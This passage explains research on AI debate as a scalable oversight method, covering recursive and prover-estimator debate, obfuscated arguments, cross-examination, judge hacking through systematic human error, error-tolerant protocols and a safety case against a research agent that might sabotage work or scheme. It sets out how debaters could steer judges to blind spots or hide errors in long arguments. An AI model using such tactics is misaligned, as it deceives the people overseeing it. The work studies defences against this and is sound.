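If discussion raises confidence without improving accuracy, it is safer to collect confidence ratings beforehand. Ratings given after the debate but before any discussion were somewhat informative. Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts from the single-judge experiment and the discussions among people, and found that 61.3% were right. This rose to 74.0% for verdicts with at least 75% confidence and 75.0% for those with at least 85% confidence, but verdicts in the second group were only 27.6% of the total.

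People who feel unsure after a debate could look for more evidence before deciding. When they feel sure, they should still expect to be wrong about a quarter of the time. Using judges' confidence to weight rewards in training is riskier, because it rewards debaters for making judges feel certain, whether or not the judges are right.

### Three verdicts on one debate, or one on each of three?

A panel of three judges also takes three times as much human time per debate as a single judge. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the verdict will be used.

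Suppose developers can afford 3,000 verdicts for training, from judges who are right 57.6% of the time on every question. With one judge per debate, the side arguing for the truth would win about 456 more debates than it lost. Chance would typically change this lead by about 54, so the lead is 8.4 times the noise. If the developers instead used the verdicts for 1,000 panels of three, each deciding by majority vote, the lead would be about 226 and the noise about 31, a ratio of 7.3. Using one judge per debate therefore gives a clearer signal, provided the extra debates cost little to produce compared with the judges' time.

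Someone deciding a single question cannot average over other debates, but two more readers would raise the chance of a correct decision from 57.6% to 61% if the readers' errors are independent. That may justify the extra time when a mistake would be serious. But if all three are likely to share a misconception about the question, adding readers makes the decision more likely to be wrong, and their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

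## Dividing a long argument so that a person checks a small part

Adding judges does not help if the full argument for an answer is too long for any of them to read. In the experiments described so far, a judge could read a debate in minutes, but a complete case for the safety of a large computer program might fill thousands of pages. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters could narrow a dispute over even such a long argument to one small part, so that a person could accept or reject the whole answer after checking only that part.

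### Halving a dispute ten times

Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 invoices add up to £512,100. The true total is £512,000, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has no time to add up the invoices, so the rules require Alice to give a subtotal for each half of the pile and Bob to say which subtotal is false. They then do the same with the half Bob picked.

| Halving | Invoices in dispute | Alice's subtotals for the two halves | Bob disputes |
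|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 (£512,100) | £256,400 and £255,700 | First half |
| 2 | 1 to 512 (£256,400) | £127,900 and £128,500 | Second half |
| 3 | 257 to 512 (£128,500) | £64,300 and £64,200 | First half |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 337 and 338 (£1,020) | £590 and £430 | Invoice 337 |

Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten halvings leave a single invoice. Alice has said that invoice 337 is for £590. The judge looks at it, finds £490 and rules against her. At each halving, the judge has also checked that the two subtotals add up to the amount in dispute. The judge therefore does ten additions and looks at one invoice, whereas adding up the full pile would take 1,023 additions. Doubling the pile adds one halving, so a million invoices would take 20.

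If Alice's total is false and her subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must also be false, so she cannot get rid of the error by moving it around. If her total is true, she can give true subtotals at every level, and the invoice Bob finally disputes will match what she said.

Researchers call this recursive debate, because each round repeats the same procedure on a smaller part of the problem. It can also work in ordinary language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program, which a second system reviews. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a software library. When the first system cites the library's documentation,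 the reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the program uses.

The judge has seen only one of the 1,024 invoices, so its being correct does not prove that the total is right. The judge can trust the total only because Bob wanted to lead the dispute to an error and could have found one if there had been one.

### What perfect debaters could settle

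Irving and colleagues apply the same procedure to counting the primes in a range too large for anyone to check every number. Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range and in each half, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half until one number is left, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. If the range runs up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, this takes a thousand halvings.

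They prove a general result of this kind for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube (polynomial growth), however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes counting the primes in a range and finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

The judge in the theorem is an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially, so on its own it could answer only fairly easy questions. If somebody shows it a proposed solution, it can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. An opponent's reply extends its reach further. Write H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge sides with Alice after reading the question q, her statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can force a win if

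there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another quantifier, "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, meaning that for any problem in the class there is a judge with which the debater who has the right answer can always win.

The theorem assumes that both debaters always make the best possible move, however much computation that takes. In the prime-counting debate, Bob must know the true count for each half to tell which of Alice's figures is false. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10¹⁵⁰ steps, which no real debater could carry out. They present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to reach this limit. They use it to argue that a judge's lack of computing power need not limit debate.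 The theorem does not show how well debate would work between debaters whose own computing power is limited.

### When neither debater can find the error

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. In free conversation, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers therefore gave the debate a recursive structure. Each debater made several claims and objected to the other's, one disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

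They also had to screen the judges, because people recruited online were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. They accepted only those who answered all five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition made sure the debate questions were too hard for the judges to answer alone.

The new rules dealt with many of the dishonest debaters' tricks, but a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, someone could construct one for every physics question they had studied. They published sample arguments but no success rates, so their report shows that people can use the trick but not how often it would fool a judge.

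Halving fails when neither debater knows where the error is. Suppose Alice takes her total from a ledger in which one of the 1,024 entries is £100 too high, and the judge can check only one entry against its invoice. Bob is certain that the total is £100 too high because he saw how much money left the account, but he can't prove it. Neither he nor Alice knows which entry is wrong, so at each of the ten halvings he has to guess which half contains the error. His chance of reaching the false entry is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Otherwise the judge checks an entry that matches its invoice, and Alice wins with a false total.

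Alice had a faulty ledger to hand, but a debater can also manufacture such an argument. Barnes and Christiano show how with formal logic. Let F be the false answer that Alice has to defend, and let A be a statement that nobody can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. Alice makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The two claims together imply F, so one of them must be false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Nobody knows whether A is true, so nobody can tell which claim is false. Alice can defend each claim in much the same way, using another unsettled statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob is as helpless as he was with the ledger.

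The judge cannot rule against everyone who gives a long argument, because honest arguments can look the same. If the ledger is correct, a dishonest Bob can insist that it contains an error somewhere and say that he doesn't know where. The judge fetches one invoice and it matches the ledger, but it almost always would even if the ledger were wrong.

Judges would need to distinguish very small differences in probability to tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments for comparison. Each had around 30 steps when less than half complete, and on the final steps the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. At 99% each, it is 74%. The verdict therefore depends on whether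 a judge can distinguish 96% from 99%, and Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they felt nearly certain.

The problem is worse when an expert's knowledge rests on experience. A physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because similar problems have always worked out that way, but still be unable to write an argument in which a layperson can check every step. The physicist may also sense that an opponent's approach is needlessly messy without being able to show why. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write such an argument in a reasonable time.

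They conclude that people can trust a long argument only when checking steps at random would probably expose an error. An argument passes this test if it is short, or if its conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. If a tenth of the invoices had to be wrong to make the total seriously misleading, fetching 22 at random would reveal an error in such a total about 90% of the time. If only one entry were false, the judge would need to fetch 512 invoices for a 50% chance of finding it.

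### Questioning a copy of the debater

Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from changing their story. Suppose Alice counts invoice 337 as £590 when she states the total, then says it is for £490 once Bob disputes that invoice. In cross-examination, the experimenters save a copy of an AI debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit. Alice has to commit to all the details early or risk contradicting herself in front of the judge.

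In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class believed to be larger, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. That result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Cross-examination achieves little against an obfuscated argument, because Alice has no need to contradict herself when every copy of her reads the same figures from the same ledger.

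Experimenters cannot save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and Christiano devised two substitutes. In the first, a debater who is surprised by an answer may go back to the point where the disputed term first came up and change their own moves. This relies on some good faith, since otherwise the debate might have to go back too many times. In the second, a teammate who has read the debate only up to the original statement answers questions about it, which gives debaters a reason to write down clearly what they mean.

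### Writing the whole argument out

One response to obfuscation is to have debaters argue only about steps they have written down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out every step. Bob reads all of it and names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the warehouse example, Alice would have to supply a copy of every invoice along with her additions, and Bob could find the false entry by comparing the copies with the ledger.

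"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do limited work. If the full argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer does not grow with T. The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers any question in a single step. The debaters have access to the same oracle, which assumes that they can accurately predict what a person would say.

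People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. The 2023 paper gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that the flaw is there. If Bob objects, a group of human raters judges whether it is. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them agree with her, and otherwise Bob wins.

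This version needs a further condition, because small errors in many estimates could add up. If the oracle's probabilities shift by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K points. The number of human answers required then grows with K². It stays the same however long the argument is, but it can still be enormous. For K = 1, the published protocol has the raters' estimate accurate to about 1/600, which takes

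192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

answers to one question. These constants serve the proof, and a practical version could presumably manage with far fewer. If every step of an argument is critical, however, K can be as large as the number of steps. Checking one step precisely enough could then take more human answers than checking them all once.

A bigger limitation is that the debaters still have to write and read the full argument in a form that a person could check, even though the person doesn't have to read it all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the reasoning is short in the system's own terms. In the 2023 paper, no person takes part in the debate after training, and a user would trust Alice's answer as long as Bob did not object.

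### Putting a probability on every part

Prover-estimator debate, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, returns to recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that part further. At the end of the recursion, a person decides whether the last small claim is true.

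In the warehouse example, Bob can now admit that he doesn't know where the error is. He is sure the ledger contains one, so he gives the whole ledger a probability of 0 of being entirely correct. He gives each half a probability of 1/2, each quarter 3/4, and each single entry 1,023/1,024. Alice earns a reward only if she can show that one of these figures is off. Whichever entry she leads the judge to, the invoice almost certainly matches, so Bob's estimate was off by only about 0.001 and she earns almost nothing. In the recursive debate, a matching invoice would have won her the debate.

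A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities when the ledger is correct. His figures for the whole ledger and its larger parts are then badly wrong but consistent with one another, and the judge checks only the last figure, for a single entry, against an invoice. That figure is off by only about 0.001, so an honest Alice also earns very little. The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments. An argument step is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its parts is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A low ρ means small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole.

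Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim about the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. In the ledger, by contrast, a single false entry makes the total false.

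The main theorem has two parts. If Alice knows the answer to every part of her argument and each step is ρ-stable, she can earn on average at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

by being honest, where d is the number of times she divides the claim, whatever Bob does. If she often gives wrong answers, some estimator can hold her average reward below this, with only moderately more computation than she uses. This holds even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. Alice therefore has a reason to look for a stable argument. If none exists, she loses even when she is right, because the protocol cannot tell her argument from a false one.

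For the invoices, both halves must be correct, so ρ is 2 and d is 10. The honest reward is only guaranteed to be 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. Developers would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal, about as many as they would need if Bob picked invoices at random. The method saves effort only when ρ is much smaller than q, the number of parts in each step. But the theorem's limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is already about 69 billion when q is 12.

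The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, since the construction needs the correct answers at every stage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on training to find him, and recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras posted the first version of the theorem in June 2025 with an error in its definition of stability. The three people who found the error helped correct it in the July 2026 revision and joined as co-authors.

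The theorem also concerns average rewards over many questions, which developers could use to train Alice to answer correctly. It does not guarantee that the judge can identify the right side in any single debate, so it is much less useful to somebody who holds one debate to make one decision.

Other researchers change the set-up further in two 2026 papers. *How to Avoid Debate* studies protocols in which a single AI system has to convince the judge without an opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* keeps two debaters, looks for protocols that use few human judgements, and represents a person as an oracle with a fixed answer to every question.

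### How much does the judge have to read?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work by the number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge reads. They consider yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits. The debate query complexity (DQC) of a question is the smallest number ℓ for which some debate protocol works with a judge who reads at most ℓ bits of the input and debate transcript combined. A protocol works if the honest debater can always secure the right verdict, whatever the opponent does. The transcript may be as long as the debaters like.

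Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a hint of limited length that depends only on the size of the input. O(log n) means at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of n. In words, debate can efficiently settle exactly those questions for which the judge needs to look at very few bits.

The proof uses cross-examination as defined in the 2023 protocol. Any such computation can be broken into logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. With m gates, the judge reads log₂ m bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's output and its two inputs. Adding up the 1,024 invoices might take 100,000 gates, at about a hundred per addition, so the judge would read 17 + 3 = 20 bits.

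Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that if every bit of a million-bit input matters, a judge must read at least around 20 bits, however complex the problem. This is because someone who reads ℓ bits can take account of at most 2^ℓ positions. Their upper limit on what the judge needs to read depends on the problem, and is 43 bits for a computation with a trillion gates.

A count of bits is a poor guide to human effort, though. In the invoice example, the judge learns that gate 61,204 received a 1 and a 0 and put out a 1. Anyone can check that against a table, but a person learns nothing about the invoices from it unless they trust that the gates add up the total. A 900-word debate, the most that Khan and colleagues' judges had to read, is around 40,000 bits of ordinary text, yet a person can read it in a few minutes. Deciding whether a study has a serious flaw might take an expert a day, even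 though the answer is a single bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effort such human judgements take as an open problem.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty gate and obfuscated arguments cannot arise. It further assumes that the judge never misreads a bit, although a person can get even the last small question wrong.

### What people have tried

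Barnes and Christiano tested recursive debate with human debaters and judges, and adapted cross-examination for people. The papers on doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and debate query complexity contain proofs but no experiments with people. The experiments with hidden stories or disputed claims about COVID-19 do not test these three methods either, because their judges read an entire short debate.

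Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a judge could decide debates between real language models with so few queries. An experiment with people would need questions whose full arguments are too long to read but whose answers the researchers know. It would also need dishonest debaters who are allowed to build obfuscated arguments, since halving already works when the honest side can find the error.

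## Systematic human error and protocols that tolerate it

Dividing a long argument can leave the judge only one small question to answer, but a wrong answer then decides the whole dispute. Collecting more answers cancels out random errors, such as careless slips, but not systematic errors, which recur on the same questions. Debaters can learn to lead the judge to those questions.

Psychologists have documented many systematic errors in human judgement, and *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists several that distort the feedback people give to AI systems. People shift their estimates towards an initial number (anchoring), change their choice between options when an irrelevant one is added, and stop searching once an answer seems good enough. Prior beliefs can also distort judgement, as the experiments on COVID-19 and obscure technologies suggest.

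### How debaters find the questions people get wrong

A low overall error rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the small questions on which debates usually end. If 2% of these questions concern exponential growth and people get 30% of those wrong, then mistakes about exponential growth occur on 0.6% of all questions and make up 60% of all mistakes.

A debater that always lies wins about one debate in 100 at first, and most of its wins come from the few debates that happen to end on a question about exponential growth. Training reinforces whatever the debater did before a win, so the debater brings up exponential growth more often. If every debate ends there, it wins 30% of the time. If it also learns which of these questions nearly everyone gets wrong, it wins almost always, even though the judges are no worse at answering questions than before.

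Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. A debater can learn to do this without a theory of human psychology, because it is rewarded for whichever arguments win. Even an honest debater can do it, by using a misleading argument to win the debate for a true answer. The verdict is then correct, but the reward still encourages the misleading argument.

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on supervising AI systems, Voudouris (2026) argues that systematic human error makes debate vulnerable even when the two debaters are equally capable, because they can steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate. He adds that juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can make matters worse when jurors share a bias.

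The case for a diverse jury is stronger against a debater that searches for weaknesses than the usual majority-vote calculations suggest. Suppose a liar can choose among 100 lines of argument, and each juror has a 10% chance of falling for each one. If the jurors' weak spots are unrelated, the majority-vote formula gives each argument a 2.8% chance of fooling at least two of three jurors. But a liar who knows the jurors' weak spots needs only one argument that works, and on average 2.8 of the 100 will.

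| Jurors | Arguments that fool a majority, on average | Chance that at least one exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 58% |
| 7 | 0.3 | 24% |
| 11 | 0.03 | 3% |

If all the jurors fall for the same ten arguments, a dishonest debater can use any of them, however large the jury is. If only two of the ten work on everyone, a larger jury can guard against the other eight but not those two. Developers therefore need jurors who make different mistakes, and it is not obvious which differences between people achieve this. Jurors of different ages and professions may still share a misconception about exponential growth.

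Developers can also make jurors' weaknesses harder to learn by choosing new jurors for every debate. A liar who doesn't know the jurors can't tell which of the 100 arguments will work on them, so the chance of fooling a majority of three is 2.8%. This protects against weaknesses particular to individual jurors, but not against weaknesses that most jurors share, which the liar would learn in training whichever jurors were chosen.

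### Does an equally persuasive opponent cancel persuasion?

Judge hacking becomes more worrying as AI systems become more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Neither comparison shows whether the people the AI systems persuaded ended up closer to the truth.

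Debate should help against a persuasive liar because the honest debater is just as persuasive. Suppose the evidence alone would make a judge three times as likely to choose the true answer as the false one. If the liar halves these odds and the honest debater doubles them, the odds remain 3 to 1. But if the judge also has a misconception that makes the false answer six times as attractive, the odds become 1 to 2, and the judge chooses the truth only a third of the time. Making both debaters more persuasive by the same amount doesn't change these odds. The honest debater has to correct the misconception itself, which is a different skill from arguing well about everything else.

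Equally able debaters may also differ in persuasiveness depending on which side they argue. Carro and colleagues found that debaters had an advantage when defending their own view, which would favour the truth if models mostly believe true things. But the long-winded critic that Kenton and colleagues trained gained its advantage by exploiting the judge.

The image experiments in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* varied how hard the AI agents searched for moves that would win over a model judge. When the judge was fixed rather than trained, searching harder made consultancy less accurate but left debate's accuracy flat. But debate barely beat averaging the judge's own readings of many random parts of an image, so the opponent seems to have prevented exploitation without adding much to what the judge could work out anyway. When the experimenters also trained the judge,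 debate did only about as well as consultancy. A human judge is more like the fixed judge, although people bring beliefs to a question that an image classifier does not have.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing this on people. In their experiment, two AI debaters used the same facts to accuse different suspects in a detective story, and a participant had to name the culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's argument, rebuttal or both to use one of four tactics: anchoring, logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. The estimated shifts towards the side using the tactic ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points. None was statistically significant on its own, but the combined shift of 8.6 points was (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

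The researchers left the other side's statements unchanged when they added the tactic, so nobody in the debate pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon. The experiment therefore measures the effect of unchallenged rhetoric. The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if the tactic had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and had not backfired with any of them. This selection probably made the effect larger than that of typical rhetoric, though debaters trained to win would also keep tactics that work.

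A capable opponent might undo some of the effect by pointing out the tactic to judges. When the researchers asked participants after their verdict whether they had noticed any bias, only 30% correctly identified the side that had used a tactic. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the participants who noticed the tactic unaided may have been more careful readers, so the difference does not show how much a warning would help.

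Participants were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But there were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so two of the stories may simply have been easier. If people do favour the first speaker, developers can randomise the order so that the bias favours the right answer as often as the wrong one. Randomising the order doesn't help with a misconception that always favours the same answer.

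### Letting the opponent overrule the person

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks whether a debate can reach a safe result even if people are sometimes systematically wrong. As in doubly-efficient debate, he represents the person as an oracle:

H : X → ΔY.

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For example, a person asked whether a study has a serious flaw might say yes with probability 0.8. When a person errs systematically, most of the probability is on the wrong answer.

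Irving starts from a procedure that would be safe if people made no mistakes or only random ones, but is unsafe in practice because they make too many. He then adds an assumption:

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions x drawn from μ.

The distribution μ gives the frequency of each question. The assumption limits the number of mistakes but not where they occur. Irving wants such assumptions to be plausible from the start, testable by experiment and useful for designing protocols, so the work needs both cognitive scientists and theorists.

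To make use of the assumption, he gives one debater a new power. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a classifier R that gives each question the value 1 or 0. If the debate consults the person on a question x with R(x) = 1, Bob may replace the answer with any other. He has to satisfy

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ,

so he can overrule the person on at most a fraction ε of questions.

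If the assumption holds and Bob knows which answers are wrong, he can mark exactly those questions and correct them. The debate then proceeds as if people never erred, and Alice cannot win with a false claim that depends on their mistakes. But a dishonest Bob can also mark questions that people answer correctly and replace their answers with false ones. Irving concludes that, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

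For example, with 10,000 equally common questions and ε = 1%, Bob can change up to 100 answers. Only some of Alice's arguments still hold after these changes, even if every human answer was correct to begin with.

| Alice's argument | Human answers for and against her claim | After Bob's changes | Does the argument survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert judgement | 1–0 | 0–1 | No |
| Ten steps that must all hold | 10–0 | 9–1 | No |
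| Majority of 300 judgements, all in favour | 300–0 | 200–100 | Yes |
| Majority of 300 judgements, four fifths in favour | 240–60 | 140–160 | No |

An argument survives only if it has enough separate support that no permitted set of changes can overturn it. This protects against mistakes even when they have a common cause, because Bob may choose the most damaging set. A jury, by contrast, offers little protection when jurors make the same mistakes. However, Alice loses when she defends many true claims, including any that depend on a single judgement with no substitute.

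Bob can't write out a decision for every possible question in advance because the list would be too long. Irving suggests cross-examining a copy of Bob, named Cliff, instead. Developers save this copy after Bob has seen the main question but before the debate begins. Whenever the debate would consult the person, the developers ask Cliff whether to reject the answer, then reset him. If Cliff rejects it, Bob decides what the answer should be.

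Developers also have to check that Cliff stays within his limit. They can do this without human judgements by drawing questions from μ and counting how many he would reject. If ε is 1%, he should reject about 50 or fewer in a sample of 5,000, whereas a rejection rate of 2% would give about 100.

The harder problem is that Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance. Irving thinks developers might build Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds, but he does not know how, because the person may face overlapping questions in different branches of an argument. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power and so can plan only for sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. Irving expects that some meaningful guarantee would still hold, but he is not confident.

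### One per cent of which questions?

The assumption about human error means little without specifying μ, the distribution of questions. Irving contrasts a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally face, with the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge. The two can be very different because debaters might concentrate on strange questions that are rare in ordinary life and that people nearly always get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore does not make a debate safe.

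In the earlier example, people were wrong on 1% of ordinary questions but on 30% of those about exponential growth. Suppose trained debaters now end every debate on exponential growth. The topic has become 50 times as common, rising from 2% of questions to all of them. More generally, if no question becomes more than K times as common in debates as it is under μ, the error rate in debates is at most

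K × ε.

With K = 50 and ε = 1%, this limit is 50%, which leaves plenty of room for the actual 30%.

Bob can overrule people only up to a limit, and whether this solves the problem depends on which distribution of questions sets that limit. The table assumes that all questions about exponential growth are equally common and that Alice relies on a majority of human answers, all of which favour her.

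| Distribution used for μ | ε | Share of answers about growth that Bob can change | Can he correct every mistake? | Can Alice's true claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 1% | Up to 50% | Yes | No, the answers could split 50–50 |
| Questions reached in debates | 1% | 1% | No, people get 30% wrong | Yes, by 99–1 |
| Questions reached in debates | 30% | 30% | Yes | Yes, by 70–30 |

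If developers use ordinary questions, Bob can correct every mistake, but he can also block true claims about a narrow topic. If they use the questions reached in debates and keep ε at 1%, most mistakes go uncorrected. Raising ε to 30% lets Bob correct them all, but Alice then needs near-unanimous support. For example, support for a true claim would fall from 80% of the answers to a 50–50 split.

Developers can always learn the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural distribution. Irving notes that the limit on human error remains an assumption in both cases. The induced distribution also shifts whenever training changes the debaters, so a measurement of human error made halfway through training may be out of date by the end.

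Manipulation makes this harder. Roger Dearnaley objects in a comment on Irving's post that a person's chance of error depends on tiredness, stress, skill and manipulation, and that manipulation can cause very predictable mistakes. The answers of Irving's oracle don't depend on the person's state. A model could allow for manipulation by treating the same question as two different questions, one asked after an honest explanation and the other after a misleading one. The second might be extremely rare in ordinary life, so tests on ordinary questions would reveal little about it.

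### How can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai, another reader, asked Irving how developers could choose ε when many of the questions they want people to answer have no known answers. Irving replied that people can answer some questions more accurately with more resources, such as a larger team with more expertise and time. If developers also know μ, they can compare ordinary judgements with these better ones to get some idea of ε.

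The comparison reveals only mistakes that the extra effort corrects. If people disagree with the team on 3% of questions, and both are wrong in the same way on another 2%, the measured error rate is 3% but the true rate is at least 5%. Experts can share a mistake for decades. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. A larger team of those physicists would probably have confirmed the error.

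Irving also suggested that developers choose a task, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the system stops making progress on it, and then lower ε slightly. He calls this option less than amazing but expects that developers will have to make such choices for many safety settings. Developers would learn how much human error they can guard against while the system still makes progress, but not how much error there is.

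Dai also gave a reason to think useful arguments might rarely survive Bob's changes. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that always correctly answers whether a computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, only a tiny fraction of all possible questions are relevant to it. Bob can change the answers to all of them without exceeding his limit, so Alice can't win unless she can prove the result without the oracle.

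Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the main question. He does in the version with Cliff, because that is when developers save the copy. Irving's reply did not address the analogy. A narrower μ would leave Bob fewer answers to change, but developers would need evidence that people are rarely wrong on that narrower set.

### Human accuracy in a safety case

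A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. Developers train the agent through debate to be honest and continue training it while it is in use. The case rests on four claims:

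1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. Being good at debate means that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Human accuracy matters most for the second claim. An agent could satisfy the first claim just by becoming very good at judge hacking, in which case its success would not be evidence of honesty. Irving, a co-author of the safety case, acknowledges that the safety case points to systematic human error as a weak point. The third claim also depends on people, because further training needs reliable judgements about the new questions that the agent's work raises. The fourth claim leaves some room for human mistakes, but a systematic mistake could affect every piece of research it applies to.

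### When every answer is right but the total is wrong

A person could judge every part of an argument correctly and still reach a false conclusion by combining the parts badly. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, make this point about using AI agents to research the safety of their successors. The research ends in an assessment of how likely the next agent is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). That assessment combines pieces of evidence that are each uncertain, and their uncertainties may be correlated.

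In one example, ten papers each offer evidence that the next AI agent is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, they could all mislead for the same reason. Treating their results as independent can then make a reviewer far too confident. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 50% probability of scheming, and each paper's favourable result would occur 80% of the time for a trustworthy agent and 40% of the time for a schemer. If the results are independent, getting all ten is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely with a trustworthy agent as with a schemer, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

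Now suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a schemer would produce favourable results just as often as a trustworthy agent. The probability of scheming is then

(0.9/1,024 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9%,

more than 90 times as high. Each paper may have reported its result correctly and been honest about its uncertainty. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

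Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlations. AI agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. Some links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but checking every pair of papers would miss others. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent, but knowing two of them determines the third.

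This is a problem for debate because, in Bowkis and colleagues' view, existing protocols assume that combining the answers to smaller questions is straightforward. Irving's proposal to tolerate a fraction ε of human errors would not fix it by itself. Bob can overrule a person's answer about one paper, but the mistake is treating the ten answers as independent. Bob could instead object that the papers share an assumption. The judge would then have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false and how much depends on it, and people may misjudge this too.

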